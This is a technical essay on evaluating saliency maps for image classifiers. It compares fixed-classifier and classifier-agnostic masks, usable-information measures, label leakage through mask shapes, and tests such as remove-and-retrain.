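DiffROAR is weaker evidence of misreporting than BlockMNIST, because it assumes that the new networks rely on the same features as the original one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this as its major limitation. The failure of the CIFAR-10 dots to transfer shows that pixels useful to a new network may be of little use to an existing one.

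*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) later repeated the BlockMNIST experiment with integrated gradients and found that resistance to adversarial perturbations isn't enough to suppress leakage. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also measured substantial leakage with integrated gradients, in a network with 99.17% accuracy. Editing that network with a single corrected example greatly reduced the leakage without lowering the accuracy. So leakage depends on the network as well as on the saliency method. Two networks can give the same answers on every image in the dataset but still respond differently to a digit in the wrong place.

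### Newer networks

Carter and colleagues tested mostly convolutional networks, which analyze an image by combining small local patterns. They showed only one example from a vision transformer, a network like ViT-B/16 that processes an image in patches, and it looked nonsensical too.

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) made a broader comparison in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. They looked for the smallest set of pixels that restores the original label in 15 ImageNet networks, including large transformers. EVA-Giant, with a billion parameters, needed only 5.4% of the image on average, while three Inception networks needed 23% to 25%. The sets also differed in position. Among the best networks of five designs, the average overlap between two networks' sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, where 1 means identical.

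This supports the earlier finding that different pixels can be enough for different networks, but it doesn't show that the pixels look like noise. The search used by Kelly and colleagues starts with large blocks and divides the important ones further, so it tends to find compact patches, which almost always lie on or overlap the object.

For Inception v3, Kelly and colleagues needed 23.9% of the image to restore the label at any confidence, whereas Carter and colleagues needed only 9.1% to keep the network 90% confident. The two groups used different images, but the stricter requirement would normally call for more pixels. The size of a "minimal" set evidently depends on the search method, as does whether its pixels form a patch or are scattered.

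On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, and took this as a sign that sparse patterns lead to errors. On ImageNet, however, Kelly and colleagues found that misclassified images needed larger sets, by about 2.6% of the image's area. They also suggest that set size partly reflects how well a network handles blanked-out images. A small set may therefore mean that the network tolerates missing pixels rather than relies on a few.

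Newer masks also transfer better between networks. When Trędowicz and colleagues gave the transformer ViT-S/16 the 10% of pixels that SEAMS had chosen for ConvNeXt-Tiny, it assigned the correct label an average probability of 60.3%. The average was 67.7% for ConvNeXt-Tiny itself and 51.6% for the transformer with a random scatter of pixels. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, accuracy fell from 94.8% to under 30% when the dots were given to another network. The random changes in the SEAMS search and the estimated pixels in the transfer test probably both improve transfer, so at least part of the drop on CIFAR-10 may come from the search and the blank fill rather than from the networks relying on different evidence.

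Gradient maps can also misrepresent what vision transformers use. *LibraGrad* (2024) traces these poor maps to an imbalance in how gradients flow backwards through the network. Correcting it improved every gradient-based method tested, across eight designs. To the extent that correcting the gradients removes noise from a map, that noise did not show what the classifier uses.

Maps based on attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different patches, have a separate problem. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) found that the internal representation of one part of an object contains a lot of information about its other parts. A map might therefore mark a bird's wing when the relevant information came from its head. Applying the mask to the input image itself greatly reduced this leakage but roughly doubled the computation required.

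### When "artefact" is the right word

A mask is an artefact if its pattern comes from the procedure rather than from how the classifier uses the photograph. The ResNet20's pixels along the bottom edge are a clear example, because a different tie-breaking rule moved them. The marks on BlockMNIST's pattern block are also an artefact if someone presents them as the reason for a prediction. But even a mask of meaningless dots is a finding about the classifier if the prediction depends on those dots under several reasonable fills and repeated searches return them.

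Masks that work by misleading the classifier are harder to label, because they do reveal something true about it. An engineer who wants to know how dirt on the lens will affect a camera system has good reason to study them. They are artefacts only if the question is what the classifier uses in an undamaged photograph.

If the dots help to predict the label, they belong on a classifier-agnostic map, but so does the dog that is still visible after they are removed.

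## Which classifiers does "any classifier" include?

Whether those dots belong on a classifier-agnostic map depends on which classifiers count. The networks that Carter and colleagues trained from scratch on the dots could read them, but most networks that already existed could not. "Any classifier" can refer to at least three families:

- existing classifiers, which somebody has already trained;
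- whole-image classifiers, which someone could get by training on whole images;
- masked-image classifiers, which someone could get by training on the masked-out images themselves.

Each family of classifiers needs a different test of whether a mask has removed all the evidence. Existing classifiers only have to be run on the masked-out images. Testing whole-image classifiers would mean training many new networks on ordinary photographs, then running them on the masked-out images. For masked-image classifiers, the new networks would be trained on masked-out images and tested on new ones.

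Żołna and colleagues switch between these families without distinguishing them. Their formula covers every setting of a network's weights and favours the settings that do best on masked-out images, so it describes masked-image classifiers. But when they checked that their masks work for classifiers in general, they used only networks trained on ordinary photographs: 17 existing ones and 20 ResNet-50s that they trained for the test.

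The algorithm approximates the masked-image family with snapshots of one pretrained ResNet-50, saved as it trains for the equivalent of 14 more passes through the photographs. All the snapshots therefore share the same architecture and starting weights. Half of the training loss comes from clean images, which also discourages networks that do well only on masked ones.

### Information that a family can use

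*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives a definition that makes the choice of family explicit. It starts with the example of encrypted messages. In Shannon's information theory, the messages contain full information about the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But an ordinary reader without the key learns nothing from them, so the amount of usable information in a message depends on what its reader can compute.

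Xu and colleagues call the permitted set of prediction functions a predictive family, V. Each function f in V takes in an image x, or no image at all (written ∅), and returns a probability for every label. Three formulas define the information that V can use to predict the label Y from the image X:

- H_V(Y|∅) = the lowest average of −ln f[∅](y) that any f in V can reach
- H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −ln f[x](y) that any f in V can reach
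- I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The last quantity, called V-information, is the drop in the lowest achievable loss when the functions in V are given the image. With two equally likely labels, the best guess without the image assigns each a probability of 0.5, so the loss is ln 2 = 0.693. If some function in V can always tell the label from the image, the loss falls to zero and the image contains 0.693 nats of usable information. The image contains no usable information if no function in V does better than guessing. When V includes every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

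Applying this to masks only requires replacing the image with the masked-out image. A mask is complete for V if the masked-out images contain no information that V can use. For the two-copies images, the smallest complete mask changes with the family:

| Family | Usable information with the left object deleted | With the right object deleted | Smallest complete mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that use only the left half | 0 | 0.693 | left object |
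| Classifiers that use only the right half | 0.693 | 0 | right object |
| Both kinds | 0.693 | 0.693 | both objects |

The functions a family of classifiers can compute matter as much as the parts of the image it uses. Suppose each image has two squares, each black or white at random, and the label is "same" if the colours match and "different" otherwise. A linear classifier can't do better than guessing, so for linear classifiers the squares contain no usable information and the map should be blank. A small neural network can compare the two squares and get every label right.

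Xu and colleagues prove that adding functions to a family never raises its best loss. A mask that is complete for a large family is therefore also complete for any smaller family inside it, so the smallest complete mask never shrinks as the family grows. The whole-image family contains the existing classifiers. If the masked-image family includes every setting of the weights, it contains both of the other families and should have the largest maps of the three.

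The definition's one technical condition is that the family must always include a function that ignores the image and gives a fixed answer. Published networks don't meet this condition, and they do worse than guessing on some images. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) reports that ResNets tend to answer "maze" or "crossword" when scattered patches of a photograph are blacked out. Adding constant guessers to the family solves the formal problem, but the ResNet result also shows why the failure of existing classifiers is weak evidence that a mask is complete. Balasubramanian and Feizi changed how a ResNet-50 processes the gaps, padding the edges of the visible region at each layer so that no sharp border appears. Without any retraining, the network then kept an accuracy above 70% with up to half of the image missing, so the visible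 parts had still contained evidence of the correct class.

V-information is an average over a dataset, whereas a saliency map usually concerns one photograph. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single inputs, which compares the probability of the correct label with and without the image. If the image raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.9, it contributes ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. If the image lowers it to 0.2, the contribution is −0.92, which means the classifier predicts better without the image.

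Measuring what each region adds to the rest of the image can also miss regions that identify the label. *Conditional probing* (2021) uses a measure of this kind, the information that a family can use beyond a given baseline. In the two-copies images, each half adds nothing once the other is available, so a map built this way would be blank even though either half is enough to identify the label. A classifier-agnostic method has to consider deleting both halves together.

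### The best classifier and the average classifier

V-information depends on the best classifier in a family, while Żołna and colleagues take a weighted average over all of them. The two approaches can lead to different maps.

Suppose that 100 classifiers label the two-copies images perfectly, that there are two equally likely labels, and that 95 of the classifiers use the left half and 5 use the right. In the entropy score of Żołna and colleagues, completely confusing a classifier is worth ln 2 = 0.693. Let masking either half cost 0.05. If all the classifiers have equal, fixed weights, the scores are:

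- left half alone: 0.95 × 0.693 − 0.05 = 0.608
- both halves: 0.693 − 0.10 = 0.593

The best mask leaves the right half unmarked, although five classifiers can still identify every label from it.

The formula is meant to prevent this by weighting each classifier in proportion to exp(−loss) on the masked-out images. With the left half masked, the 95 left-half classifiers have to guess, so their loss is 0.693 and their weight is 0.5 each. The five right-half classifiers have no loss and a weight of 1 each. The left-half classifiers' share of the total weight falls from 95% to 47.5/52.5 = 90.5%, which is just enough to change the result:

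| Region masked | Fixed weights, 95 and 5 | Weights after masking, 95 and 5 | Weights after masking, 99 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 0.608 | 0.577 | 0.629 |
| Both halves | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.593 |

When 95 classifiers use the left half and 5 use the right, the formula now marks both halves. When the split is 99 to 1, it marks only the left again. With these settings, the right half appears on the map only if at least four of the 100 classifiers use it. An average can therefore miss evidence that some classifier could use, even when the weights favour the classifiers that survive.

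Under V-information, the left mask is incomplete in both cases, because one right-half classifier is enough to show that 0.693 of usable information remains. This criterion matches the phrase "any classifier could use" better than an average does, but it also lets a single odd classifier add a region to the map, as in a union of maps.

Żołna and colleagues assume that every classifier starts with the same weight, and they treat each setting of a network's parameters as a separate classifier. A 95-to-5 split is still possible if far more settings make the network use the left half than the right, because left-half classifiers then dominate the average from the start.

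The result also depends on how they calculate the loss. They average it over the images, whereas an ordinary Bayesian calculation would add it up. Adding it up over ten images would reduce each left-half classifier's weight from 0.5 to 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Even in the 99-and-1 case, masking the left half alone would then score only 0.011, and the best mask would cover both halves. In their experiments, they used a loss that counts clean and masked-out images equally. This halves the loss of the left-half classifiers and raises their weight to 0.707. In the 95-and-5 case, masking the left half alone then scores 0.595 and is narrowly the best mask.

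The algorithm may do better than these sums suggest, because it never calculates the weights and instead keeps training one classifier. If the masks cover the left half, training pushes that classifier towards the right half, even if few settings of the weights would use it, and the masker then has to adjust. Older snapshots of the classifier help here, because a masker that faced only the newest one could uncover the left half as soon as it covered the right, and the two networks could keep switching between halves. The localisation error on ImageNet was almost the same with the latest classifier alone, so this switching was probably not a serious problem there.

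### What the background gives away

Żołna and colleagues conclude that CASM's masked-out images retain no useful evidence because, after inpainting, the images show only background. Their conclusion assumes that the background contains no useful evidence.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and fish, and removed the objects in three ways. Two versions replaced the whole box around the object, one with black and the other with copies of a strip of the background. The third blacked out only the object, which left its outline visible. They tested ResNet-50s trained on the original photographs and others trained on the altered ones. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

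| What replaces the object | Trained on whole images | Trained on images without the object |
|---|---|---|
| Box filled with background | 40.5% | 50.3% |
| Black box | 32.9% | 54.3% |
| Black hole in the object's shape | 42.2% | 70.9% |

Every network did far better than guessing, so a mask that covers exactly the object is incomplete for both the whole-image and the masked-image families. The network trained on whole images also depended on the background when the object was present. Xiao and colleagues estimate that, for about 35% of the original photographs, it needed the background to choose the correct label.

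Five existing ImageNet classifiers scored only 12% to 21% on the images whose box was filled with background. A ResNet-50 trained on the same kind of image could label half of them correctly, so testing only the five existing classifiers would have wrongly suggested that hardly any evidence remained.

Xiao and colleagues looked for the reason but didn't find it. Training with finer labels made networks slightly less dependent on the background, and training on more photographs made almost no difference. Part of the gap may come from the labels themselves, since an ImageNet classifier can output "seashore" when the fish is gone, which describes the photograph sensibly but is the wrong class.

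Some of the accuracy in the table comes from the deleted boxes rather than the background, because a box still shows how large the object was. To estimate how much this helps, Xiao and colleagues took a network trained on objects against plain black, so that it had no backgrounds to learn from, and tested it on the images without objects. It scored about 23% on the two versions with deleted boxes. The size of the box therefore helps, but not enough to explain the 50.3% and 54.3% in the table.

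More recent classifiers can infer more from backgrounds than the five ImageNet networks could. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled the gaps by inpainting, under human supervision. Six existing classifiers then picked the photograph's original label out of 1,000 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. In a larger group of 35 classifiers, the best had the original label among their top five guesses about 40% of the time.

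Even the wrong answers were informative. About a quarter of them were among the 25 labels most similar to the correct one, roughly nine times as many as chance would produce. For example, a stretch of water may not identify a species of fish, but it rules out most land animals. V-information counts this partial evidence because it uses the probabilities of the labels, whereas accuracy depends only on the final answer.

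An inpainting program can restore some of the removed evidence. Xiao and colleagues avoided such programs because one might have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect. The supervision should have caught the obvious cases, but it can't rule out subtler traces of the missing object.

These results don't directly measure how much evidence CASM leaves in an image. Its masks cover about half of each image on average, so they may remove a lot of background along with the object. But the 37 classifiers in the inpainting test could easily have missed any background evidence that remained. They were all ResNets, VGGs and DenseNets, and Bersch and colleagues found that older convolutional networks were among the weakest at using backgrounds, while the newer BEiT and ConvNeXt designs were the strongest. Fan and colleagues got their best masks when the classifier could still label about 10%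 of the damaged images, so those masks certainly left usable evidence.

A direct test would be to train new classifiers of several designs on CASM's masked-out images. If any succeeded on fresh images, the masks would be incomplete for the masked-image family. If all failed, the masks might still be incomplete, because training doesn't always find the best classifier in a family.

### What the shape of the mask gives away

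A serious complication for the masked-image family is that a classifier can recover a label from the outline of an object-shaped hole, even after every pixel of the object is gone. In the table above, networks trained on images with a black box reached 54.3% accuracy, and those trained on images with an object-shaped hole reached 70.9%. The hole leaves more of the background visible, but it also shows the object's outline.

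Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information. Write C for the label, M for the mask and x′ for the masked-out image after filling. Using Shannon information, they show that

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′|M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M|x′)

The left side is all the information the filled image gives about the label. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known. The second is the information the mask gives by itself. The third is the information the mask would add once the filled image is known, and it is zero if the hole is plainly visible.

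Their example is a task with two labels, "object on the left" and "object on the right". A good masker deletes the object wherever it is. If the fill is black, the position of the hole reveals the label. The remaining pixels add nothing to that, so the sum is 0 + 0.693 − 0 = 0.693, and a new classifier can still be right every time. If the fill blends in perfectly and leaves the same empty scene whichever side the object was on, nobody can tell where the hole was. The third term then rises to 0.693, and the total falls to zero, even though the masks are the same as with the black fill.

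Nobody designed this masker to pass on the label, but the leak is much worse when a masker and a classifier are trained together and both rewarded when the classifier is right. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies methods of this kind, which show the classifier a masked-in image and penalise the masker for keeping too many pixels. The paper proves that if the image determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as labels, the best strategy keeps at most one pixel. The masker can recognise the digit itself and signal it by which pixel it keeps, whatever that pixel's colour. For example, it can keep the first pixel for a 1 and the second for a 2.

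One published method, L2X, did almost exactly this on handwritten digits. Jethani and colleagues compared the accuracy of each method's own classifier with that of an independent one, which they had trained on random selections of pixels and which therefore couldn't have learned a code:

| Method | Its own classifier | Independent classifier |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, keeping one pixel in 784 | 96.0% | 11.4% |
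| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X, by Jethani and colleagues, trains the classifier on random selections as well, so the masker has to choose pixels that are informative in themselves. Two radiologists also ranked the methods' maps of 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of four.

*Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) had already deliberately produced a similar code by adding four solid rectangles to pictures of the digits 0 to 4. The masks often kept rectangles and none of the digit, yet the classifier was still about 99% accurate. Disturbing the masks with randomly placed patches reduced its accuracy to about 33% for some digits.

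Codes can also be partial, which makes them harder to notice. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of hot chocolate in cold weather and of iced drinks in warm weather. Temperature always matters, because it determines which sales figures to use. But a masker can delete the temperature on every warm day, and the classifier can learn that a missing temperature means warm weather. The predictions stay just as good with one fewer feature, so training rewards this. The paper proves that this can happen whenever the label depends only on which range a feature falls in and the method replaces deleted features with a fixed value.

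In their experiments, such a feature was relevant to every example, but INVASE marked it about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. Their own method typically marked it every time. It replaces deleted values with random draws from the rest of the data, so that a deletion is hard to detect. This approach is less promising for photographs, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Independently drawn replacements would look like static and make the deletion obvious.

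### When the masker and the classifier compete

CASM's training doesn't reward the masker for encoding the label in its mask. The masker scores well when the classifier is confused, so a mask that revealed the label would lower its score. The proofs by Jethani and colleagues and by Ellinson and colleagues concern cooperating networks, so they don't apply to CASM.

The accidental leak does carry over to CASM. CASM deletes pixels by setting them to zero, which leaves a visible hole, and its classifier trains on the resulting images. If the holes reveal the labels, the classifier can learn to predict the labels from them. The masker then scores worse and has to change the shape of its masks.

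This can put pixels on the map that contain almost no evidence. Suppose half of the photographs show a giraffe and half show a crocodile, and that the animal can stand anywhere on a large, uniform lawn. A mask that fits the animal exactly costs 0.05, and a square that contains it costs 0.08. Compare a classifier that ignores the shapes of holes with one that has learned to read them:

| Mask | Classifier ignores the shape | Classifier reads the shape |
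|---|---|---|
| Exact outline | 0.693 − 0.05 = 0.643 | 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 |
| Square | 0.693 − 0.08 = 0.613 | 0.693 − 0.08 = 0.613 |

The best mask fits the animal if the classifier ignores shapes, but is the square if the classifier uses them. The square includes grass only because the grass hides the animal's outline. Competition therefore suppresses the leak but makes the map too large. Żołna and colleagues' experiments don't show how often this happens. Training a network only on the shapes of CASM's masks, as Rong and colleagues did with masks from gradient methods, would show how much the shapes still reveal about the label.

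A better family for a classifier-agnostic map would be classifiers trained on images with holes unrelated to the label. This family includes the independent classifier of Jethani and colleagues and the networks that Carter and colleagues trained on a random 5% of the pixels. Swapping masks between photographs could also produce such holes, so that a giraffe sometimes has a crocodile-shaped hole in it. These classifiers can learn to use evidence that ordinary networks neglect, but they can't learn a link between the holes and the labels.

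Two difficulties remain. Ellinson and colleagues point out that one network has to handle an enormous number of possible holes, so it may miss evidence that a more specialised network would find. And a classifier may not need to learn the link, because a giraffe-shaped hole filled with black looks like the silhouette of a giraffe. When Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 only on whole photographs, using a larger set of them, it correctly labelled 55.8% of the images with object-shaped holes, compared with 34.0% of those with black boxes.

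## Which notion do the standard tests reward?

Researchers who compare saliency methods seldom state which classifiers a map is supposed to cover. They run one or more standard tests and report which method scores best. Each test keeps some things the same and lets others change, and this choice can determine in advance which notion of saliency does better.

| Test | What stays the same | What determines the score |
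|---|---|---|
| Localisation | boxes or outlines drawn by people | how well the map matches them |
| Saliency metric | a trained classifier | its confidence in a crop, and the crop's size |
| Deletion | the original classifier | how far its output falls on damaged images |
| Remove-and-retrain | the labels and the network's design | the accuracy of a new network trained on damaged images |
| Weight randomisation | the image and the saliency method | how much the map changes when the weights do |

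The two-copies dataset shows the effect. Suppose the object covers 10% of the image in each copy, and people have drawn a tight box around both. One map marks what the left-half classifier f uses, and the other marks what any classifier could use. Both are perfect answers to their own questions, but their scores differ:

| Measure | Map for f (left object) | Agnostic map (both objects) |
|---|---|---|
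| Box around the largest marked region | correct | correct |
| F1 score against the best single box | 1 | 0.67 |
| Share of all object pixels found | 50% | 100% |
| Share of the image deleted to make f fail | 10% | 20% |
| Accuracy of a new classifier after the deletion | unchanged | no better than guessing |

The first row is a draw because the usual procedure accepts a match with any labelled box. The F1 score, which Żołna and colleagues also report, combines precision and recall. Only half of the agnostic map lies inside any one box, so its precision is 0.5 and its score drops. Deletion favours the map for f, because the agnostic map spends half its pixels on a copy that f ignores. Retraining reverses the order, since a new classifier can learn from the copy that the map for f leaves behind. (The last row ignores anything the outline of the hole gives away about the label.)

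### The saliency metric

Dabkowski and Gal proposed a test that needs no labelled boxes. It draws the tightest box around the salient region, enlarges that crop to the classifier's usual input size and runs the classifier on it. The score is

s(a, p) = ln(max(a, 0.05)) − ln(p)

where a is the box's share of the image and p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. Lower is better. A crop of a quarter of the image with p = 0.8 scores −1.39 + 0.22 = −1.16, while the whole image with p = 0.9 scores 0.11. The floor of 0.05 stops a method from gaining by shrinking the box without limit.

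Halving the box lowers the score by 0.69 if p doesn't change, so it improves the score unless p falls by more than half. The metric therefore rewards a small region that is sufficient by itself. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, a map of one strawberry could easily beat a map of them all. This favors fixed-classifier maps that look for a small sufficient region and penalizes any map that is meant to be complete.

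As a control, Phang and colleagues tested a fixed rectangle in the centre that covers half of every image. It scored −0.09, better than the best masker they trained, which scored −0.03.

Keeping the whole image scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.44 = 0.64 for the correct label. The rectangle covers half the area, which lowers its score by about 0.70, so its score of −0.09 implies a typical probability of about 0.55. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so cutting off the edges lowers this probability only a little. The rectangle contains no information about the photograph or the classifier, and it located objects poorly, with an error of 68.1%.

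### The same masker in both settings

Phang and colleagues also ran the most careful comparison of the two notions. They used a ResNet-50 classifier and the same simple masker throughout, and changed only the training objective and whether the classifier stayed fixed or kept learning. For each combination, they searched at random over the size and smoothness penalties and the learning rate. They kept the settings with the lowest localisation error on 50,000 photographs held out from the ImageNet training set, 50 per class.

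| Training objective | Localisation error: fixed | Localisation error: agnostic | Saliency metric: fixed | Saliency metric: agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-out, raise entropy | 39.7% | 34.3% | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Masked-out, lower the label's probability | 41.2% | 34.0% | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Masked-in only | 39.8% | 40.3% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Masked-in and masked-out entropy | 35.7% | 33.4% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
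| Masked-in and masked-out probability | 38.0% | 33.8% | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The agnostic masker does better on localisation in four of the five rows, and the fixed masker does better on the saliency metric in four of the five. With the best objective (the fourth row), the agnostic masks covered 47.1% of the image on average and the fixed ones 35.5%. A map of everything a classifier could use should be larger, but the saliency metric penalises area.

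Two measures of localisation can also disagree. Phang and colleagues also scored the masks against hand-drawn outlines in another collection of photographs, OpenImages, using pixel average precision, which combines precision and recall over every threshold. With the best objective, the agnostic masker led by 60.2 to 57.3. But the fixed masker in the second row, which has the worst localisation error in the table, had the highest score, 64.2.

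Design choices can also improve one score while worsening the other. When Phang and colleagues filled the deleted areas with a neural inpainting program during training, the fixed masker's saliency metric improved from 0.04 to −0.03, but its localisation error rose from 36.1% to 39.6%. The agnostic masker changed in the same way. Phang and colleagues chose designs by localisation error, so they dropped the inpainting. If they had chosen by the saliency metric, they would have kept it and published different maps.

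For the final test, they trained a new pair of maskers for longer and ran them on ImageNet's official validation set, which Żołna and colleagues had also used:

| Official validation set | Fixed classifier | Agnostic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error, Żołna and colleagues | 53.5% | 36.1% | 17.4 points |
| Localisation error, Phang and colleagues | 39.7% | 35.8% | 3.9 points |
| Saliency metric, Phang and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

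Almost all of the narrowing comes from a better fixed masker, since the agnostic error barely changed between the two papers. The earlier experiments suggest that the fixed masker improved through tuned penalties and an added masked-in loss. Żołna and colleagues trained their baseline on masked-out entropy with no smoothness penalty. When Phang and colleagues used the same objective and tuned the penalties, the gap was 5.4 points. The best smoothness weight in their search was 0.01 for the fixed masker and zero for the agnostic one, so the penalty seems to give the fixed masker some of the benefit that the agnostic masker gets from a changing classifier. Adding the masked-in loss then lowered the fixed masker's error by 4.0 points and the agnostic masker's by only 0.9, which left a gap of 2.3. These steps can't be added up exactly, because the two papers used different training schedules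 and the tuning experiments used different photographs.

A gap of 2 to 4 points is still several times the 0.3-point spread that Żołna and colleagues found across ten training runs, so it is probably real. As with CASM, though, some of it may come from the masker getting better features as the classifier trains.

On the official set, the saliency metric ranked the two maskers in the opposite order. With the same design, the fixed masker had led by 0.04 to 0.11 on the held-out photographs. Phang and colleagues describe the official results as consistent with the earlier ones, which is true of localisation but not of this metric. Both scores also became far worse, probably in part because the held-out photographs came from the ImageNet training set, so the classifier may already have learned their labels. The average is also fragile because −ln(p) has no upper limit. A single photograph with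 p = 0.001 adds 6.9 to the total, as much as doubling the box's area ten times. A few confident mistakes by the classifier could reverse a lead of 0.07, and neither result is good evidence about which masks are better.

Phang and colleagues found that localisation takes very little training. An agnostic masker trained on ten photographs per class had an error of 38.5%, only 2.7 points above that of the fully trained one. Maskers that used only the last two groups of layers in the classifier did about as well as those that used all five, so those two groups must already contain most of the information about the object's location. A low localisation error is therefore weak evidence that a masker has learned which pixels any classifier could use.

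### Human outlines as a measure of explanation

The definition of the localisation error doesn't include a classifier. Żołna and colleagues give this as a reason for using it, since they wanted maps that don't depend on a classifier. But it is a flaw for someone who wants to explain a particular classifier, because a faithful map of the classifier that detects snow instead of polar bears would fail.

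The flaw matters in medicine, where researchers often check maps against areas that experts have outlined. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, applied five saliency methods to 11 networks on three datasets. They define the quality of an explanation as its agreement with the expert's outline. One of their measures takes as many top-ranked pixels as the outline contains and reports the share that fall inside it. A random ranking would score roughly the outline's share of the image, which gives a useful yardstick:

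| Dataset | Outline's share of the image | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18.1% | 19.5–37.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 29.7% | 29.3–45.8% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 0.9–3.3% |

In most of the statistical comparisons, larger networks scored no better than smaller ones. For collapsed lung, several networks could pick out the sick patient from a pair of one sick and one healthy about 86% of the time, but their maps matched the outlines little better than chance.

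Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may be relying on cues outside the outlined regions, and they add that such small outlines make the measure very sensitive to slight misplacement. If the networks are relying on those cues, they are the reason for the low scores, and the maps may be excellent explanations. But saliency methods that mark the wrong pixels would also score low, even if the networks were fine. A low score can therefore signal a problem, but identifying it requires running the classifier on altered images.

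### Deleting pixels and training again

Deletion on the original classifier is the closest match to the fixed-classifier view, since it tests the same network that the map describes. Its weakness is that the network was not trained on images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters by deleting 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar images rather than from lost evidence.

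Their remedy is remove-and-retrain. For every image in the training and test sets, it ranks the pixels with the saliency method under test and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. It then trains five new networks from random weights on each damaged dataset. The lower their average accuracy, the better the saliency method.

Hooker and colleagues tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly anyway, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until the test began removing the informative features.

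On photographs, three common methods (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than deleting pixels at random and no better than a simple edge detector, which ignores the network. Two other methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both compute gradients on 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Deleting the pixels these two methods ranked highest tended to remove whole objects.

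Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one the map explains. They argue that if accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network. The two-copies dataset is a counterexample, because the deletion that makes a new classifier fail includes the right-hand object, which f never used. They also note that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the evidence is gone, and they expect it to then drop suddenly at some level of deletion.

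They even describe a correction for models that select their own features, which is to blank out the inputs the model is known to ignore before testing it, so that a new model can't start using them. For f, this means blanking the right half of every image. If the left object were then deleted, a new classifier could only guess, and the map for f would get the highest score. The correction turns remove-and-retrain into a test of fixed-classifier saliency. But it requires knowing which pixels the classifier ignores, which the map was supposed to show.

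Phang and colleagues ran the test on their two maskers. Accuracy fell steeply for both, and the agnostic masks removed more of the useful information. The two-copies example predicts this result, so the result is weak evidence about which map better describes the original classifier.

### Recent criticism of retraining tests

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that remove-and-retrain measures whether a method finds all the features relevant to the task. An explanation only has to find the features that influence the model, and a trained model may not use every relevant feature. This is the distinction between the two notions of saliency, which they reach by studying how explanations are evaluated.

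They also identify a more technical fault, which they call the sign issue. Many methods give negative scores to pixels that count against a label, and remove-and-retrain deletes the highest scores first, so it leaves these pixels in place. Suppose long ears suggest "basset" more strongly than "beagle". The ears then get a high score on photographs of bassets, where the test deletes them, and a negative score on photographs of beagles, where they stay. Ears now appear only on beagles, so they are more informative than before the deletion, and a new network can use them to recognise the breed.

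Cai and colleagues propose ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores, or keeping the top-ranked pixels and deleting the rest. In their preferred version, they keep the top-ranked pixels, freeze the original network's internal layers and retrain only its final layer. This ties the test much more closely to the network being explained and is about 100 times faster than full retraining. In small experiments, integrated gradients consistently ranked first under the tests that keep pixels, while its rank under remove-and-retrain varied between networks. They count this in favour of their tests because theory predicts that integrated gradients should rank first. That reasoning is partly circular, since the test is supposed to check the theory. On a large transformer, integrated gradients did no better than random even under their tests. Keeping pixels also brings back the leak described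 earlier, in which the positions of the remaining pixels reveal the label.

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) shows that retraining can't test how a method orders the important pixels. If two images differ clearly in their first two pixels and hardly at all in the third, a new classifier can tell them apart until both of the first two pixels are removed. A method that ranks the first pixel above the second therefore gets the same score as one that ranks them the other way round, even if the original classifier relies far more on one of them.

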